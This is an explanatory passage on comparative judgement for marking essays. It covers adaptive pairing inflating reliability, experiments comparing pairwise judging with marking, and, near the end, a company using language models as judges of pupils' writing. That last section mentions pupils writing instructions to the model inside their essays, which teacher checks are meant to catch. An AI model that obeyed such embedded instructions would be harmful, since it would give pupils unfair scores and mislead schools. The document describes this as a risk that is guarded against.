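Bramley and Sylvia Vitello then compared adaptive with random pairing on the same 150 GCSE essays, each a diary entry or blog of about 500 words. Benton and Gallacher later reused these essays. A different panel of GCSE English examiners judged the essays under each method.

| | Adaptive pairing | Random pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 18 | 16 |
| Appearances per essay | 14.4 | 13.3 |
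| Standard deviation of scores | 4.65 | 1.77 |
| How often an essay one standard deviation above average should beat an average one | 99% | 85% |
| Reported reliability | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Reliability after correction | 0.84 | no correction made |

For the correction, the adaptive panel also compared 20 of the essays in an all-play-all design, in which every essay was due to meet every other one once. Nobody chose these pairs on the basis of earlier results, so the distances between the 20 essays were free of the stretching and could show how much the adaptive scale exaggerated them. (Not quite every pair took place. One judge dropped out, and the researchers excluded another who disagreed with the rest and had spent an average of one second on each decision.)

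Hamilton and Tawn reanalyzed the data, combining all the comparisons from both panels. Each essay then appeared in about 31 comparisons, more than twice as many as in the adaptive study, but the standard deviation fell to 1.52 and the reliability was lower than the 0.97 from the adaptive comparisons alone. More evidence should make scores more reliable, so the 0.97 can't have been right.

Even the corrected reliability of 0.84 is well above the 0.72 from random pairing, so adaptive pairing may have made the scores more reliable as well as inflating the reliability figure. The outside measures don't support this, however. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, correlated both sets of scores with the marks that the exam's Principal Examiner gave to the same essays and to a different essay by the same pupils. The scores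 from random pairing correlated slightly better with these marks. Measurement error weakens correlations, so if both scales had measured the same quality, the adaptive scores should have correlated about 8% more strongly than the random ones. The correction may have left some inflation in place. The two panels also had no judges in common, so the random panel may have happened to share more of the Principal Examiner's views.

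### The replies

In 2015, before Bramley and Vitello's experiment, Pollitt argued that the simulations didn't represent real data. In Pollitt's own simulations, the essays varied in quality as widely as those in earlier adaptive studies, and the inflation matters much less when differences are that large. Bramley and Vitello replied that this was circular, because they believed adaptive pairing had exaggerated the spread in those earlier studies.

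Digital Assess took the criticism seriously. As Kimbell recounts, Camila Rangel-Smith and Declan Lynch investigated the problem in 2018 by simulating sessions with 100 pieces of work and up to 40 rounds. They found that the reliability coefficient was too high in the first ten rounds or so under every condition they tried. In later rounds, adaptive pairing continued to inflate it when judges were inconsistent. When judges were consistent, adaptive pairing could reach a given level of true reliability ten rounds sooner than random pairing.

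They recommended pairing essays less closely, with a gap of 1.5 to 2.5 logits instead of 0.67, and advised users not to trust the coefficient before round 15 for the smaller gap or round 12 for the larger. In conversations with Kimbell in 2020, Bramley agreed that a gap of 1.5 was sensible and that 15 rounds would remove the bias. Both sides accepted that the original software had inflated its figures. RM, the company that later acquired the software, adopted the changes, and RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar* acknowledges that the concerns "were real".

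Bramley still asked Kimbell whether adaptive pairing was worth the trouble, when random pairing gives a secure result with somewhat more judging. Kimbell replied that adaptivity is a matter of degree and that users can reduce it without abandoning it.

How many comparisons adaptive pairing saves depends on how widely the quality of the work really varies, which Pollitt and Bramley disagreed about. Suppose quality follows a normal curve. If its standard deviation is 6.6 logits, the value Rangel-Smith and Lynch used for expert judges, most random pairs are lopsided and the average pair gives only about 17% of the maximum information, so adaptive pairing saves many comparisons. Bramley considers 1.9 logits realistic. With that value, the average random pair gives about 50% of the maximum and a pair 1.5 logits apart gives 60%, so the safer version of adaptive pairing saves only about one comparison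 in six. A pair 2.5 logits apart gives 28%, which is worse than pairing at random.

Hamilton and Tawn favor keeping adaptive pairing and changing the analysis. Researchers often stabilize Bradley–Terry scores with a penalty that pulls extreme scores inward, partly because an essay that has won all its comparisons would otherwise have an infinite score. The most common penalty depends on an essay's share of wins. This works poorly with adaptive pairing, where even the best essays win only a little over half the time once they are paired with essays of similar quality. The penalty reduced the standard deviation only from 4.60 to 3.76 when applied to the adaptive comparisons of the 150 essays.

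Hamilton and Tawn tried a different penalty, which is equivalent to giving every essay a small fraction of a win over every other essay. This reduced the standard deviation to 1.91, or 1.43 with a stronger setting, close to the value from all the comparisons combined. But the stronger setting compressed the scores from random pairing too much, so no single setting suits every study.

Hamilton and Tawn also propose a correction that adapts to the pairing rule. The researcher treats the estimated scores as true, simulates the exercise many times with the same rule, and measures how far the new estimates overshoot. Subtracting the overshoot from the original scores removed nearly all the bias in their simulations. The method requires knowing exactly how the software chose its pairs, and they could not apply it to the 150 essays because those details were no longer available.

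No More Marking, the largest provider of comparative judgment, had meanwhile stopped investigating its own adaptive system.

### How many comparisons are enough

Advice on this question is easy to misread. Some of it gives the total number of comparisons divided by the number of essays, and some gives the average number of times each essay appears, which is twice as large because each comparison involves two essays.

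In a 2019 meta-analysis of 49 assessments, none of them adaptive, San Verhavert and colleagues found that the number of appearances best predicted scale separation reliability. About 10 to 14 appearances gave a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 gave 0.90. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* (2022), a simulation study, puts the number needed higher, at 41, although this depends partly on the number of items and how much they vary.

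Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, ran a larger meta-analysis of 101 datasets, about a quarter of them from outside education. They recalculated every coefficient from the original decisions because some published figures relied on a faulty formula. Their sample depends on which researchers still had data to share. They obtained data for 33 of the 102 papers that qualified, and added eight more reports suggested by the researchers they contacted.

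Here too, among datasets with fewer than 52 appearances per item, scale separation reliability was higher on average with adaptive pairing (0.92) than without it (0.85). Kinnear and colleagues therefore based their advice on the 64 datasets that they knew to be non-adaptive. They recommend at least 20 appearances per item. This supports the older rule of collecting ten times as many comparisons as there are works, since each comparison involves two works. RM Compare reports the recommendation as "as few as 10 comparisons per item" and contrasts it with Verhavert's 26 to 37, but Verhavert's figures count appearances per item, so the comparable figure is 20.

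Kinnear and colleagues also compared scale separation reliability with split-half reliability, the correlation between scores from two random halves of the judges. Across all 101 datasets, the median scale separation reliability was 0.91 and the median split-half reliability was 0.79. Some of this gap is expected because each half has only half the comparisons, which the Spearman–Brown formula roughly corrects for. On the line they fitted to the non-adaptive datasets, a scale separation reliability of 0.70 corresponds to a split-half reliability of 0.38, or about 0.55 after correction. For 0.80, the corrected value is about 0.73. The customary threshold of 0.70 was therefore too low even without adaptive pairing, and they recommend 0.80 instead.

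The two coefficients can differ widely when there are few judges. In an unpublished study with nine novices, scale separation reliability was 0.76 and split-half reliability was only 0.26. The standard errors used to calculate scale separation reliability treat every decision as a separate opinion. That assumption is as doubtful here as it was for Thurstone's students, and more doubtful for a language model that makes thousands of decisions. Split-half reliability keeps each judge's decisions in the same group, so disagreement between judges lowers the correlation between groups. Kinnear and colleagues therefore still advise researchers to report split-half reliability when they apply comparison to an unfamiliar kind of work.

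Collecting more comparisons doesn't always produce high reliability. In three of the datasets, each item appeared more than a hundred times, and scale separation reliability was still below 0.80. The judges in all three were members of the public comparing food (cold-brew coffee, ice cream and pizza), and they may have liked different things.

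## The Cambridge experiment that turned marks into comparisons, 2018

Comparative judgment still looked better than ordinary marking after researchers corrected the inflated reliability figures. For the 150 English essays, scores from randomly paired comparisons predicted the same pupils' other results better than one examiner's marks did. In 2018 Benton and Gallacher used these essays to find out why, and concluded that judges had gained nothing from seeing two essays side by side.

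### The conjecture

Benton and Gallacher proposed that comparative judgment is just multiple marking "with a very simple mark scheme and using 'fancy statistics'". Several judges see each essay and decide only which of two is better, and a statistical model combines their decisions.

Exam boards rarely do any of this with marks, so studies that test comparative judgment against marking usually compare a dozen pooled judgments with a single raw mark. If comparative judgment does better, any of these differences could be the reason.

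### How the marks became comparisons

The 150 essays suited this question because examiners had already scored them by both comparison and marking. The two panels had compared them, and 17 examiners had each marked the whole set for Child, Munro and Benton's (2015) *An experimental investigation of the effects of mark scheme features*.

Benton and Gallacher took the list of comparisons from the random panel and replaced every decision with one based on examiners' marks. Where judge 10 had compared essays 108 and 20, for example, they looked up the marks that examiner 10, a different person, had given those two essays and counted the one with the higher mark as the winner. If the marks were equal, they picked the winner at random. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the new wins and losses, as they would for real comparisons.

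Differences in severity cancel here too, since Hill's marks and Marsh's would both place essay A above essay B, although neither teacher has compared the two. The experiment needed many examiners because comparisons made from one examiner's marks would only reproduce that examiner's ranking.

The real comparisons and those derived from marks therefore used the same pairs, the same number of judgments per essay and the same kind of model. If seeing two essays together improves people's judgment, the real comparisons should have given better scores.

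Benton and Gallacher judged which scores were better by their predictive value, the correlation with the same pupils' results elsewhere. Those results were teacher-marked English language coursework and the whole English literature GCSE. They avoided reliability coefficients because adaptive pairing inflates them, and because coefficients for marks and for comparisons may not be comparable.

### What predicted best

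| Scores from | Judgments per essay | Minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with English literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One raw mark | 1 | 7 | 0.482 | 0.540 |
| One scaled mark | 1 | 7 | 0.512 | 0.576 |
| Adaptive comparison | 14.4 | 25.2 | 0.512 | 0.578 |
| Random-pair comparison | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.572 | 0.611 |
| Comparisons made from marks | 13.4 | 93.8 | 0.562 | 0.650 |
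| Two raw marks, averaged | 2 | 14 | 0.556 | 0.620 |
| Two scaled marks, averaged | 2 | 14 | 0.577 | 0.646 |
| Mean of 17 raw marks | 17 | 119 | 0.660 | 0.740 |
| One mark from the Principal Examiner | 1 | unknown | 0.608 | 0.692 |

The real comparisons predicted coursework very slightly better than the comparisons made from marks, and English literature slightly worse. On this evidence, a judge who chooses between two essays does about as well as an examiner who marks them separately.

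The scaled marks show how much of comparison's advantage came from removing differences between examiners. Benton and Gallacher scaled each mark by subtracting the examiner's average and dividing by the standard deviation of that examiner's marks. This made a single mark as predictive as adaptive comparison, which had a reported reliability of 0.97. It also closed a third of the gap between a single mark and random-pair comparison for coursework, and half of the gap for literature.

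Scaling may have had more to correct here than in a normal exam, because Child and colleagues had trained half their examiners on the exam's usual mark scheme and half on a version with a new layout. The examiners with the new layout used a wider range of marks.

The Principal Examiner's single mark predicted better than two ordinary examiners' marks or 13 comparisons. So individual judgments can improve, but in this case the improvement came from who was judging. The average of 17 less senior examiners predicted even better.

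### Why comparison cost so much

Each comparison of two essays took 3.5 minutes on average, or 1.75 minutes per essay. An essay that appears in 13.4 comparisons takes 23.5 minutes of examiners' time, slightly more than three marks at 7 minutes each. But the scores from random pairing predicted only about as well as two marks.

The comparisons made from marks suggest a reason. The increase in correlation from one mark to two in the table implies, by the Spearman–Brown formula, that a single mark has a reliability of about 0.50. Because a correlation with an outside measure grows with the square root of reliability, the formula also predicts a correlation of 0.65 for the average of 13 marks and 0.66 for the average of 17. Benton and Gallacher did find 0.66 for 17 marks, but when they turned about 13 marks per essay into comparisons, the correlation was only 0.562.

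Converting the marks into comparisons lost most of the benefit of those extra marks. A mark out of 40 places an essay relative to every other essay the examiner has marked, whereas a win or a loss relates it to only one other essay and doesn't record the size of the difference. Real comparisons have the same limitation, so a judge needs to make many of them.

More comparisons would have improved the scores but taken longer. Kinnear and colleagues later recommended that each item appear in 20 comparisons, which would take 35 minutes per essay, as long as marking it five times.

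The marking time is a rougher estimate than the comparison time. Software timed the comparisons, but the 7 minutes for marking comes from a questionnaire in which examiners recalled how long they had spent on this essay and a shorter question together. Benton and Gallacher put the total at about 11 minutes and divided it in proportion to the marks available, 40 and 14. That division gives about 8 minutes for the essay, not 7. Comparison would then take almost exactly as long as three markings, so the conclusion still holds.

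The judges in this study read about 300 words a minute, a normal speed on a screen, so they probably read both essays and decided almost at once. Judges could perhaps work faster, since Benton and Gallacher mention a No More Marking blog post that reported an average of 23 seconds for comparing two GCSE English essays. With the 500-word essays in this study, that would mean reading nearly 3,000 words a minute.

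### Did both methods measure the same thing?

Comparison and marking could predict equally well while measuring different qualities, so Benton and Gallacher correlated the scores from random pairing with the average of the 17 marks and got 0.80. The comparison scores had a reliability of 0.72, so even a perfect measure of the same quality would have correlated with them at only 0.85, the square root of 0.72. The observed correlation was close to that limit, so the two methods measured much the same thing.

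They also checked whether judges had used length as a shortcut. Very short essays got low scores, but very long ones did no better than essays of average length. The pattern was similar for the comparison scores, the average marks and the Principal Examiner's marks, so the comparison judges did not favor long essays more than the markers did. These judges were experienced markers of this exam, which may be why they agreed with the markers about length. The study had no measure of handwriting.

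### How far the result goes

Coursework marks were available for only 128 pupils, so a correlation of 0.57 has a standard error of about 0.06. The experiment could easily have missed a real advantage of 0.05 in correlation for either method. It also covered only one task, and Benton and Gallacher warn that other subjects may suit comparison better.

The judges worked on screen, while the markers worked on paper. The markers had been trained for the study but had never marked this exam before, which should have helped the comparison side. Breaking ties at random added some noise to the comparisons made from marks, which also favored the real comparisons. Despite these two advantages, real comparison had no clear lead.

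The difference in time matters more. Examiners spent about 7 minutes marking each essay, while judges spent 1.75 minutes per essay when comparing, and their choices were just as good. If examiners had to mark an essay in 1.75 minutes, their marks might be much worse, and comparison would then have an advantage over rating at the same speed.

Benton and Gallacher recognized that comparing may be fast because it is simple. They asked whether examiners could be equally quick if they gave each essay an intuitive score from 1 to 10, and a model then corrected for differences in severity between examiners. Their data couldn't answer this because no one had scored the essays that way. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, later tested a faster form of marking.

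It is also hard to be sure that judges who are told to compare do. Bramley (2022), in *Editorial*, reports that some judges could only reach a decision by marking both scripts, even when told not to. Markers may also compare each essay with others they remember, as Pollitt argued. The experiment tests the two sets of instructions, and how judges and markers think may differ less than their instructions do.

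### A history exam where comparison was cheaper

In *Marking reliability studies 2017*, Holmes, Black and Morin (2017) of Ofqual, England's exam regulator, got a more favorable result for comparison. They used 60 answers to each of three AS-level history questions. Judges compared random pairs of these answers, guided by a diagram of what makes a good answer. When the researchers used all the judgments, comparison, marking and ranking predicted pupils' marks on another history paper about equally well across the three questions.

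The researchers then examined how many judgments were needed, focusing on one question. Marking each answer twice gave a correlation of 0.54 with the other paper. By drawing random subsets of the comparisons, the researchers found that they could match this correlation with each answer appearing in five comparisons. At 2.5 minutes per appearance, that takes 12.5 minutes per answer, while they estimated that double marking takes up to 30 minutes.

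Nobody timed the marking, so Holmes and colleagues assumed it took about 15 minutes per answer, the time examiners said they had spent ranking each one. This assumption could be quite wrong without changing the result, since comparison would still take less time unless an examiner could mark an answer in just over 6 minutes.

The number of comparisons is less certain. With 60 answers, the correlations have a standard error of about 0.09. The model was also close to failing at around 150 comparisons in total, roughly the number in question, and Holmes and colleagues advise collecting many more to be safe. The judges may also have been unusually well prepared, since they had a day's training and about half had ranked all 60 answers before comparing any. Still, this is decent evidence that the Cambridge finding on cost doesn't apply to every exam.

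### Single decisions in twenty datasets

In *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks*, Gill (2022) tested judges' individual decisions without combining them into scores. Gill used 20 datasets from earlier trials in which examiners had compared exam scripts in geography, sociology, English and mathematics. For every pair, Gill noted which script the judge had preferred and which had the higher original mark, then checked each choice against the two candidates' marks on other papers in the same subject.

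The choice based on marks agreed better with the other papers in 16 of the 20 datasets. For one English language exercise, the correlations were 0.66 for marks and 0.57 for comparisons. Some datasets come from the same exercise, so they are not 20 separate tests, but marks were still ahead in eight out of ten when the datasets were grouped by exercise.

This is stronger evidence against comparison than the Cambridge result in one respect. Marks did better even though the two scripts in a pair usually had different markers, whose differences in severity could still put the pair in the wrong order.

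In another respect the test favored marking, because it generally used whole exam scripts. A script's mark adds up an examiner's decisions on many separate answers, whereas a judge had to weigh up all those answers at once, often while comparing scripts from two different years' exams. A win for marking is easier to explain in those conditions than with a single essay.

In the four exercises where each script had several comparisons, Gill combined them with a Bradley–Terry model and correlated the resulting scores with results on another paper. The original marks still predicted those results better in three exercises. In the fourth, sociology, the two methods were nearly level, with correlations of 0.67 for comparison and 0.66 for marks.

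Gill offers two possible reasons why marks did better. Comparison may produce poorer decisions, or it may reward skills that marks on other papers don't capture. If the second explanation is right, comparison should do better when the outside measure is also a set of comparison scores. Walland and Benton report that a follow-up study tested this with GCSE English essays and found no difference in predictive value. That makes the second explanation less likely, at least for English essays.

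A 2013 study by Gill and Bramley had found the opposite, that examiners were better at relative judgments than absolute ones. Those examiners had no mark scheme when they judged which grade a script deserved. Gill suggests this explains the difference, since a mark scheme gives examiners something fixed to compare the work with. If so, comparison may help most where the alternative is rating with little guidance.

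### Comparison without the statistical model

Benton and Gallacher had added statistics to marks. Jones (2025) tested the statistical part of the conjecture the opposite way, by removing the statistical model from comparisons. *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* reanalyzed published studies using raw scores, which are in effect counts of wins. The model made little difference in most studies, but in about a fifth of cases the raw scores were less reliable and less valid than the modeled ones.

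The Bradley–Terry model helps to explain this. As Hamilton and Tawn note, an essay's number of wins is a sufficient statistic in this model. Once we know which essays were compared, we need only the win totals to estimate the scores, and it doesn't matter which of its opponents an essay beat. If every essay has the same number of comparisons against opponents of similar average quality, counting wins gives nearly the same ranking as fitting the model. The model matters more when some essays have much stronger opponents than others, as they do under adaptive pairing.

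So Benton and Gallacher probably overstated the role of the statistics when they wrote that they explained much of comparison's apparent advantage. But Jones's result doesn't show that comparing improves judgment. How severe a judge is doesn't affect comparisons, even before anyone fits a model. That would explain why scaling improved the marks and why removing the model usually did little harm to the comparisons.

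### What to test with language models

Comparison could work because each judgment is better, or because it produces more judgments and combines them well. For examiners, most of the Cambridge evidence supports the second explanation. Developers who use language models as judges should ask them to compare if comparing improves each judgment, but if the gain comes from pooling, they could ask for several ratings and average them instead.

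The Cambridge method also works with models, and the test is cleaner because the same judge can both rate and compare the essays. A researcher could have a model rate each essay separately, use the ratings to pick a winner in each pair, and then ask the model to compare those pairs directly. If the direct choices agree better with an outside measure than the rating-based choices do, comparing has improved the individual judgments. The researcher could also average as many ratings of each essay as it has comparisons, to see whether pooled ratings do equally well.

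Ties would be a bigger problem than they were with marks out of 40. If a model gives nearly all essays a 2, 3 or 4 out of 6, at least three pairs in ten will tie. Breaking these ties at random would make the ratings look worse than they are, so the researcher should report tied pairs separately or average several ratings before picking a winner.

Examiners made a comparison in half the time they took to mark one essay, and this speed was the best argument for comparison in the Cambridge data. A language model has to process two essays for a comparison but only one for a rating, so each comparison probably takes more computation.

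## Comparison and rating at equal examiner time, 2026

Benton and Gallacher had left open whether examiners could mark as quickly as they compare if the scoring were simpler. Walland and Benton tested something close to this in early 2021 and published the results in March 2026. Three quick marks per essay took half as long as ten comparisons and predicted pupils' results about as well.

### Marking without the exact mark

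Examiners normally mark these GCSE English essays out of 40. For technical accuracy, for example, they pick one of four levels, each with its own description, and then one of the four marks within that level. Senior examiners told Walland and Benton that the second step is difficult and slow. In levels-only marking, examiners skip it and pick only a level, from 0 to 6 for content and organization and from 0 to 4 for accuracy. The two levels add up to a score out of 10.

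Fifteen examiners took part, all with at least three years' experience of marking GCSE English. Walland and Benton drew three sets of 150 essays from the June 2019 exam, with the same spread of original marks in each. The examiners compared one set in random pairs (100 pairs each) and ranked another in packs of ten (eight packs each). Ten of them gave levels-only marks to the last set, so each essay received five marks. Using separate sets prevented examiners from working faster on essays they had already read, but differences in results between the methods may partly reflect differences between the essays.

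The study measures predictive value by rank correlation with the same pupils' marks for a similar essay in another English language paper. Walland and Benton removed one examiner's comparisons and rankings because they fitted the other examiners' so badly, which left an average of 18.7 comparisons per essay instead of 20. They kept that examiner's levels-only marks.

### What each method cost

The software timed every task. Judging a pair took 3.65 minutes, giving a levels-only mark took 3.13 minutes and judging a pack of ten took 30.6 minutes. To time ordinary marking, Walland and Benton analyzed the time records of 5,431 real exam papers, 180 of which had no answer to the essay question. Papers with an essay took 8.92 minutes longer to mark than similar papers without one.

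The table gives the time each method would need for 1,000 essays. The number of judgments is the number of marks an essay receives, or the number of pairs or packs it appears in.

| Method | Judgments per essay | Examiner hours | Reliability | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels-only | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels-only | 2 | 104 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Comparison | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
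| Ordinary marking | 1 | 149 | not measured | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Ranking in tens | 3 | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Levels-only | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Comparison | 6 | 183 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Levels-only | 5 | 261 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Comparison | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Ranking in tens | 7.5 | 381 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Comparison | 18.7 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

Judging an essay once still took less time by comparison (1.8 minutes) than by marking (3.1 minutes). But one levels-only mark predicted about as well as four comparisons, and three marks about as well as ten, so comparison took more time overall to predict about equally well.

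The predictive values of comparison, ranking and levels-only marking did not differ significantly, even with all the judgments included. That test was weak because each method was used on different essays. A method with a predictive value of 0.74 would have differed significantly only from one at about 0.62 or below. A better test sets each method against the original marks for the same essays. The predictive value of three levels-only marks was 0.08 higher than that of the original mark (p = 0.009). Comparison's was 0.10 higher with all the comparisons included. But in the time that ordinary marking takes, examiners could have made only about five comparisons per essay, and the resulting scores would have predicted no better than the original marks.

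The difference in time between the two methods doesn't come from slower examiners having done the comparing. Nine examiners contributed usable data on both tasks, and their typical times averaged 3.2 minutes both for a pair and for a single levels-only mark.

Individual speeds varied widely, however, from a typical 38 seconds per pair for the fastest examiner to six and a half minutes for the slowest. *Judges’ views on pairwise Comparative Judgement and Rank Ordering* (Walland, 2022) reports interviews in which one examiner described sometimes deciding after a paragraph or two, while others reread the essays or fell back on a mark scheme. Two examiners typically took less than a minute, and their choices fitted the overall scale slightly better than average. In levels-only marking, by contrast, the three slowest examiners agreed best with their colleagues. Haste may therefore harm comparison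 less than levels-only marking, but there were too few examiners to establish that. If everyone had averaged 1.9 minutes per pair with no loss of quality, ten comparisons would have taken as long as three levels-only marks.

### Why the reliability figures are hard to compare

The reliability of levels-only marking comes directly from how much examiners disagreed about the same essay. Real differences between essays made up 63% of the variation in single scores, differences in severity 3%, and all other disagreement 34%. Averaging three examiners' scores divides the last two parts by three, so the reliability becomes

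63 / (63 + 37/3) = 0.84

The 3% also helps explain why comparison had so little advantage. Comparison cancels differences in severity between examiners, but these examiners hardly differed in severity. Removing those differences completely would have raised the reliability of a single score only from 0.63 to 0.65.

For comparison and ranking, Walland and Benton used a variant of scale separation reliability:

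reliability = variance of scores / (variance of scores + mean squared error)

They preferred the new formula to the usual one, scale separation reliability, because it came closer to the true reliability in simulations. With four comparisons per essay, scale separation reliability was −0.62, which is impossible for a share of variation. It was negative because the estimated errors were larger than the spread of the scores. With ten comparisons it was 0.66, while the new formula gave 0.75. Kinnear and colleagues recommend a minimum of 0.80 for scale separation reliability, which would require about 16 comparisons per essay and take 487 hours in total.

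Both formulas depend on how far the model stretches the top and bottom scores, and plain scores out of 10 are not stretched. The figures can also be misleading. Ranking had the highest reliability, 0.92, but a lower predictive value than two levels-only marks. The essays may be partly responsible, since the original marks for this set also predicted slightly worse than those for the other two. But the model also treats one examiner's ranking of ten essays as a series of separate choices. If that examiner likes long essays, the preference affects the whole pack, and the model counts the resulting consistency as evidence about quality. Holmes and colleagues similarly note that converting rankings into pairs inflates reliability because the pairs are not independent.

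### Studies more favorable to comparison

Steedle and Ferrara (2016), in *Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring*, got better results for comparison on essays written for two prompts. A comparison took 94 seconds on average, while scoring one essay against a rubric (a table of criteria and levels) took 119 seconds. About nine judgments per essay gave a reliability above 0.80, and the comparison scores correlated slightly better with a multiple-choice writing test than the rubric scores did.

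The times favor comparison only if one decision is as informative as one rubric score. If nine judgments means that each essay appeared in nine pairs, the comparisons took about seven minutes per essay, enough time for an examiner to give three and a half rubric scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of those scores would also reach a reliability of 0.80 if a single score had a reliability of at least 0.53. One levels-only mark had a reliability of 0.63, so a few pooled rubric scores might have done as well as comparison did in this study.

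The history exam that Holmes and colleagues studied makes a better case for comparison, which matched double marking there in 12.5 minutes per answer. Nobody timed the marking, but the question was worth only 12 marks, so an answer probably took no longer to mark than a 40-mark English essay. If each marking took the 8.92 minutes that the essay did, double marking would still take nearly 18 minutes.

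But double marking is a modest benchmark. *Review of double marking research*, which covers studies up to 2014, concludes that the more recent studies found double marking only slightly more reliable than single marking.

People also quote the history result alongside a much faster judging speed than the examiners used. No More Marking's *How long does it take to assess one class's essays* cites the study for the claim that four judgments per essay match traditional marking, and allows 30 seconds per judgment, so a class of 30 would take one hour. The history examiners averaged five minutes per comparison, so comparing 30 answers, with each appearing four times, would have taken them five hours. Shorter writing takes less time to judge, but the history study didn't test whether four judgments are enough when each takes 30 seconds. No More Marking itself advises against using so few.

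### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from studies using different marking methods as the baseline for comparative judgment. In Walland and Benton's study, ten comparisons took 18 minutes per essay. Three ordinary marks would take nearly 27 minutes, at nearly nine minutes each, while three levels-only marks would take about nine minutes, at about three minutes each.

Comparison might therefore have beaten ordinary double marking on the Cambridge essays too. On these essays, one ordinary mark and one levels-only mark predicted almost equally well (0.63 and 0.62). If a second ordinary mark helps as much as a second levels-only mark, two ordinary marks would have a predictive value of about 0.68 and take 18 minutes per essay. Eight comparisons reached 0.69 in under 15 minutes. The earlier Cambridge experiment suggested the opposite, partly because Benton and Gallacher put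 the time for a mark at only seven minutes. Double levels-only marking reached 0.68 in just over six minutes, so simplifying the mark scheme saved far more time than switching to comparison would have.

Each extra page of work adds more examiner time to comparison than to marking, because comparison needs many more readings. Comparison suits short pieces with elaborate mark schemes better than long pieces with simple ones.

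Results also depend on how researchers measure success. With six comparisons per essay, Walland and Benton got a predictive value of 0.66, not far below the 0.74 they got with nearly 19, but reliability was only 0.58. Predictive value levels off sooner than reliability because it rises only with the square root of reliability. Holmes and colleagues could stop after five comparisons because they had chosen predictive value as their target. A school that wants each pupil's score to be stable would need more comparisons.

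Two studies that aimed for equal reliability found that rubrics and comparative judgement took almost the same time. In *Judging texts with rubrics and comparative judgement* (2017), researchers randomly assigned judges to one method or the other and gave both groups the same 35 texts. The groups took similar amounts of time to produce a stable ranking. In *Improving Self-Reflection Assessment Practices*, Coertjens, Lesterhuis and colleagues used 22 reflections by Belgian medical students on their clinical work. Two rubric scores per text gave a reliability of 0.56 in about 24 minutes, and seven comparisons gave 0.55 in 22 minutes.

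Coertjens and colleagues then continued comparing and reached a reliability of 0.70 after 28 minutes per text. Rubrics would take about four raters and 48 minutes to reach 0.70, by the Spearman–Brown formula. But the 0.70 for comparison is a scale separation reliability, which Kinnear and colleagues' conversion puts at a split-half reliability of only about 0.55, no better than that of the two rubric scores. The rubric time is also uncertain, because it comes from a course administrator's estimate.

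### Training examiners to rank

If people are naturally better at comparing, practice in comparing might make them better markers. Greatorex, Sutch and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating a new method for standardising essay marking using levels-based mark schemes*, tested this with ten examiners and an AS-level history exam. Before marking a real exam, examiners go through standardization, in which they practice on sample essays and get feedback from the principal examiner. The ten examiners trained this way for one essay question. For another, they learned to rank the sample essays from best to worst before learning to mark them. Half the examiners used ranking for one question and half for the other. After each kind of training, they marked 50 essays, each out of 50 marks.

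The ordinary procedure worked slightly better. Marks given after it differed from the principal examiner's by an average of 3.8, compared with 4.3 after ranking. Nine of the ten examiners said that ranking took longer. They had to reread essays to place each new one, and the number of essays to compare it with kept growing.

This is weak evidence against comparative judgment itself, because the examiners still gave marks at the end and no statistical model combined their rankings. They also knew the ordinary procedure better, and the ranking version came with a different, shorter mark scheme. Part of the larger error was severity. Examiners marked 0.9 lower on average after ranking, a shift that comparison would have canceled. When Greatorex and colleagues instead measured distance from the average examiner and adjusted for the spread of the marks, the two procedures were practically equal.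 Ranking also showed signs of producing closer agreement on some of the best and worst essays, where marking tends to be least reliable, but learning to compare did not make these examiners more accurate overall.

### More reliable than which ratings?

Comparison produces more reliable scores than one mark from one examiner, which is what most exam essays get, as long as each essay is compared enough times. The human evidence supports this, but not the stronger claim that people judge more consistently when they compare.

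Some of the most direct evidence comes from a part of Holmes and colleagues' study that used no pairs. Each examiner ranked all 60 history answers, with six or seven sample answers as fixed points. On average, an examiner's ranking correlated with the principal examiner's at 0.59, compared with 0.57 for examiners who had marked the answers. Agreement among examiners was 0.52 for ranking and 0.53 for marking. The ranking group included more people who had never marked that exam, so ranking may have helped them keep up with more experienced markers. But if relative judgment were much more consistent than absolute judgment, the gap should have been larger.

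With a simple mark scheme, pooling several marks can take less examiner time than comparison. The case for comparison is stronger when rating is slow or examiners differ widely in severity. Sickinger, Brunfaut and Pill (2025) found that experienced teachers judged scripts by young learners of English more quickly and reliably by comparing them than by scoring several features separately (analytic rating). Levels-only marking, which the teachers did not try, might have narrowed the gap.

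## Language models as comparative judges of pupils' writing in UK schools

No More Marking ran comparative judgment for schools for about ten years with teachers as the only judges, then added language models as judges in 2025. This is the most direct transfer of the human method to language models, because the company kept the paired comparisons and the statistics and changed only who judges. The company sells the service (one set of Year 10 mock exams costs £700 plus VAT, according to its *AI-Enhanced CJ*), and it also produced nearly all the published figures on how well the service works.

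### How teachers and the model share the judging

Pupils usually write by hand, so a model first transcribes a scan of each piece. A language model then reads two transcripts, along with a list of criteria, and picks the better piece. Teachers also compare pieces, without seeing the model's choices.

Schools decide how to split the judging between the model and teachers. In *Comparative Judgement & AI*, No More Marking recommends that the model make 90% of the decisions and teachers 10%, so that teachers see every essay twice. The company's sales page, *Rapid, Reliable Essay Marking with AI-Enhanced Comparative Judgement*, lists up to 18 comparisons by the model and two by teachers for each essay. The teachers' comparisons are meant to catch bad transcripts and pupils who write instructions to the model in their essays.

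The company also says this split cuts the judging time for a class of 30 from an hour to six minutes. Teachers take about 30 seconds per decision, so six minutes is enough for 12 decisions. Showing each essay twice would take 30 decisions, or 15 minutes.

The order of the two pieces can affect a model's choice. In January 2025 the company reported in *Superintelligent judges* that a model changed 23% of its choices when staff swapped the pieces. To offset this, the company had the model judge every pair twice in its first school trial that March, according to Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could 'revolutionise' assessment*.

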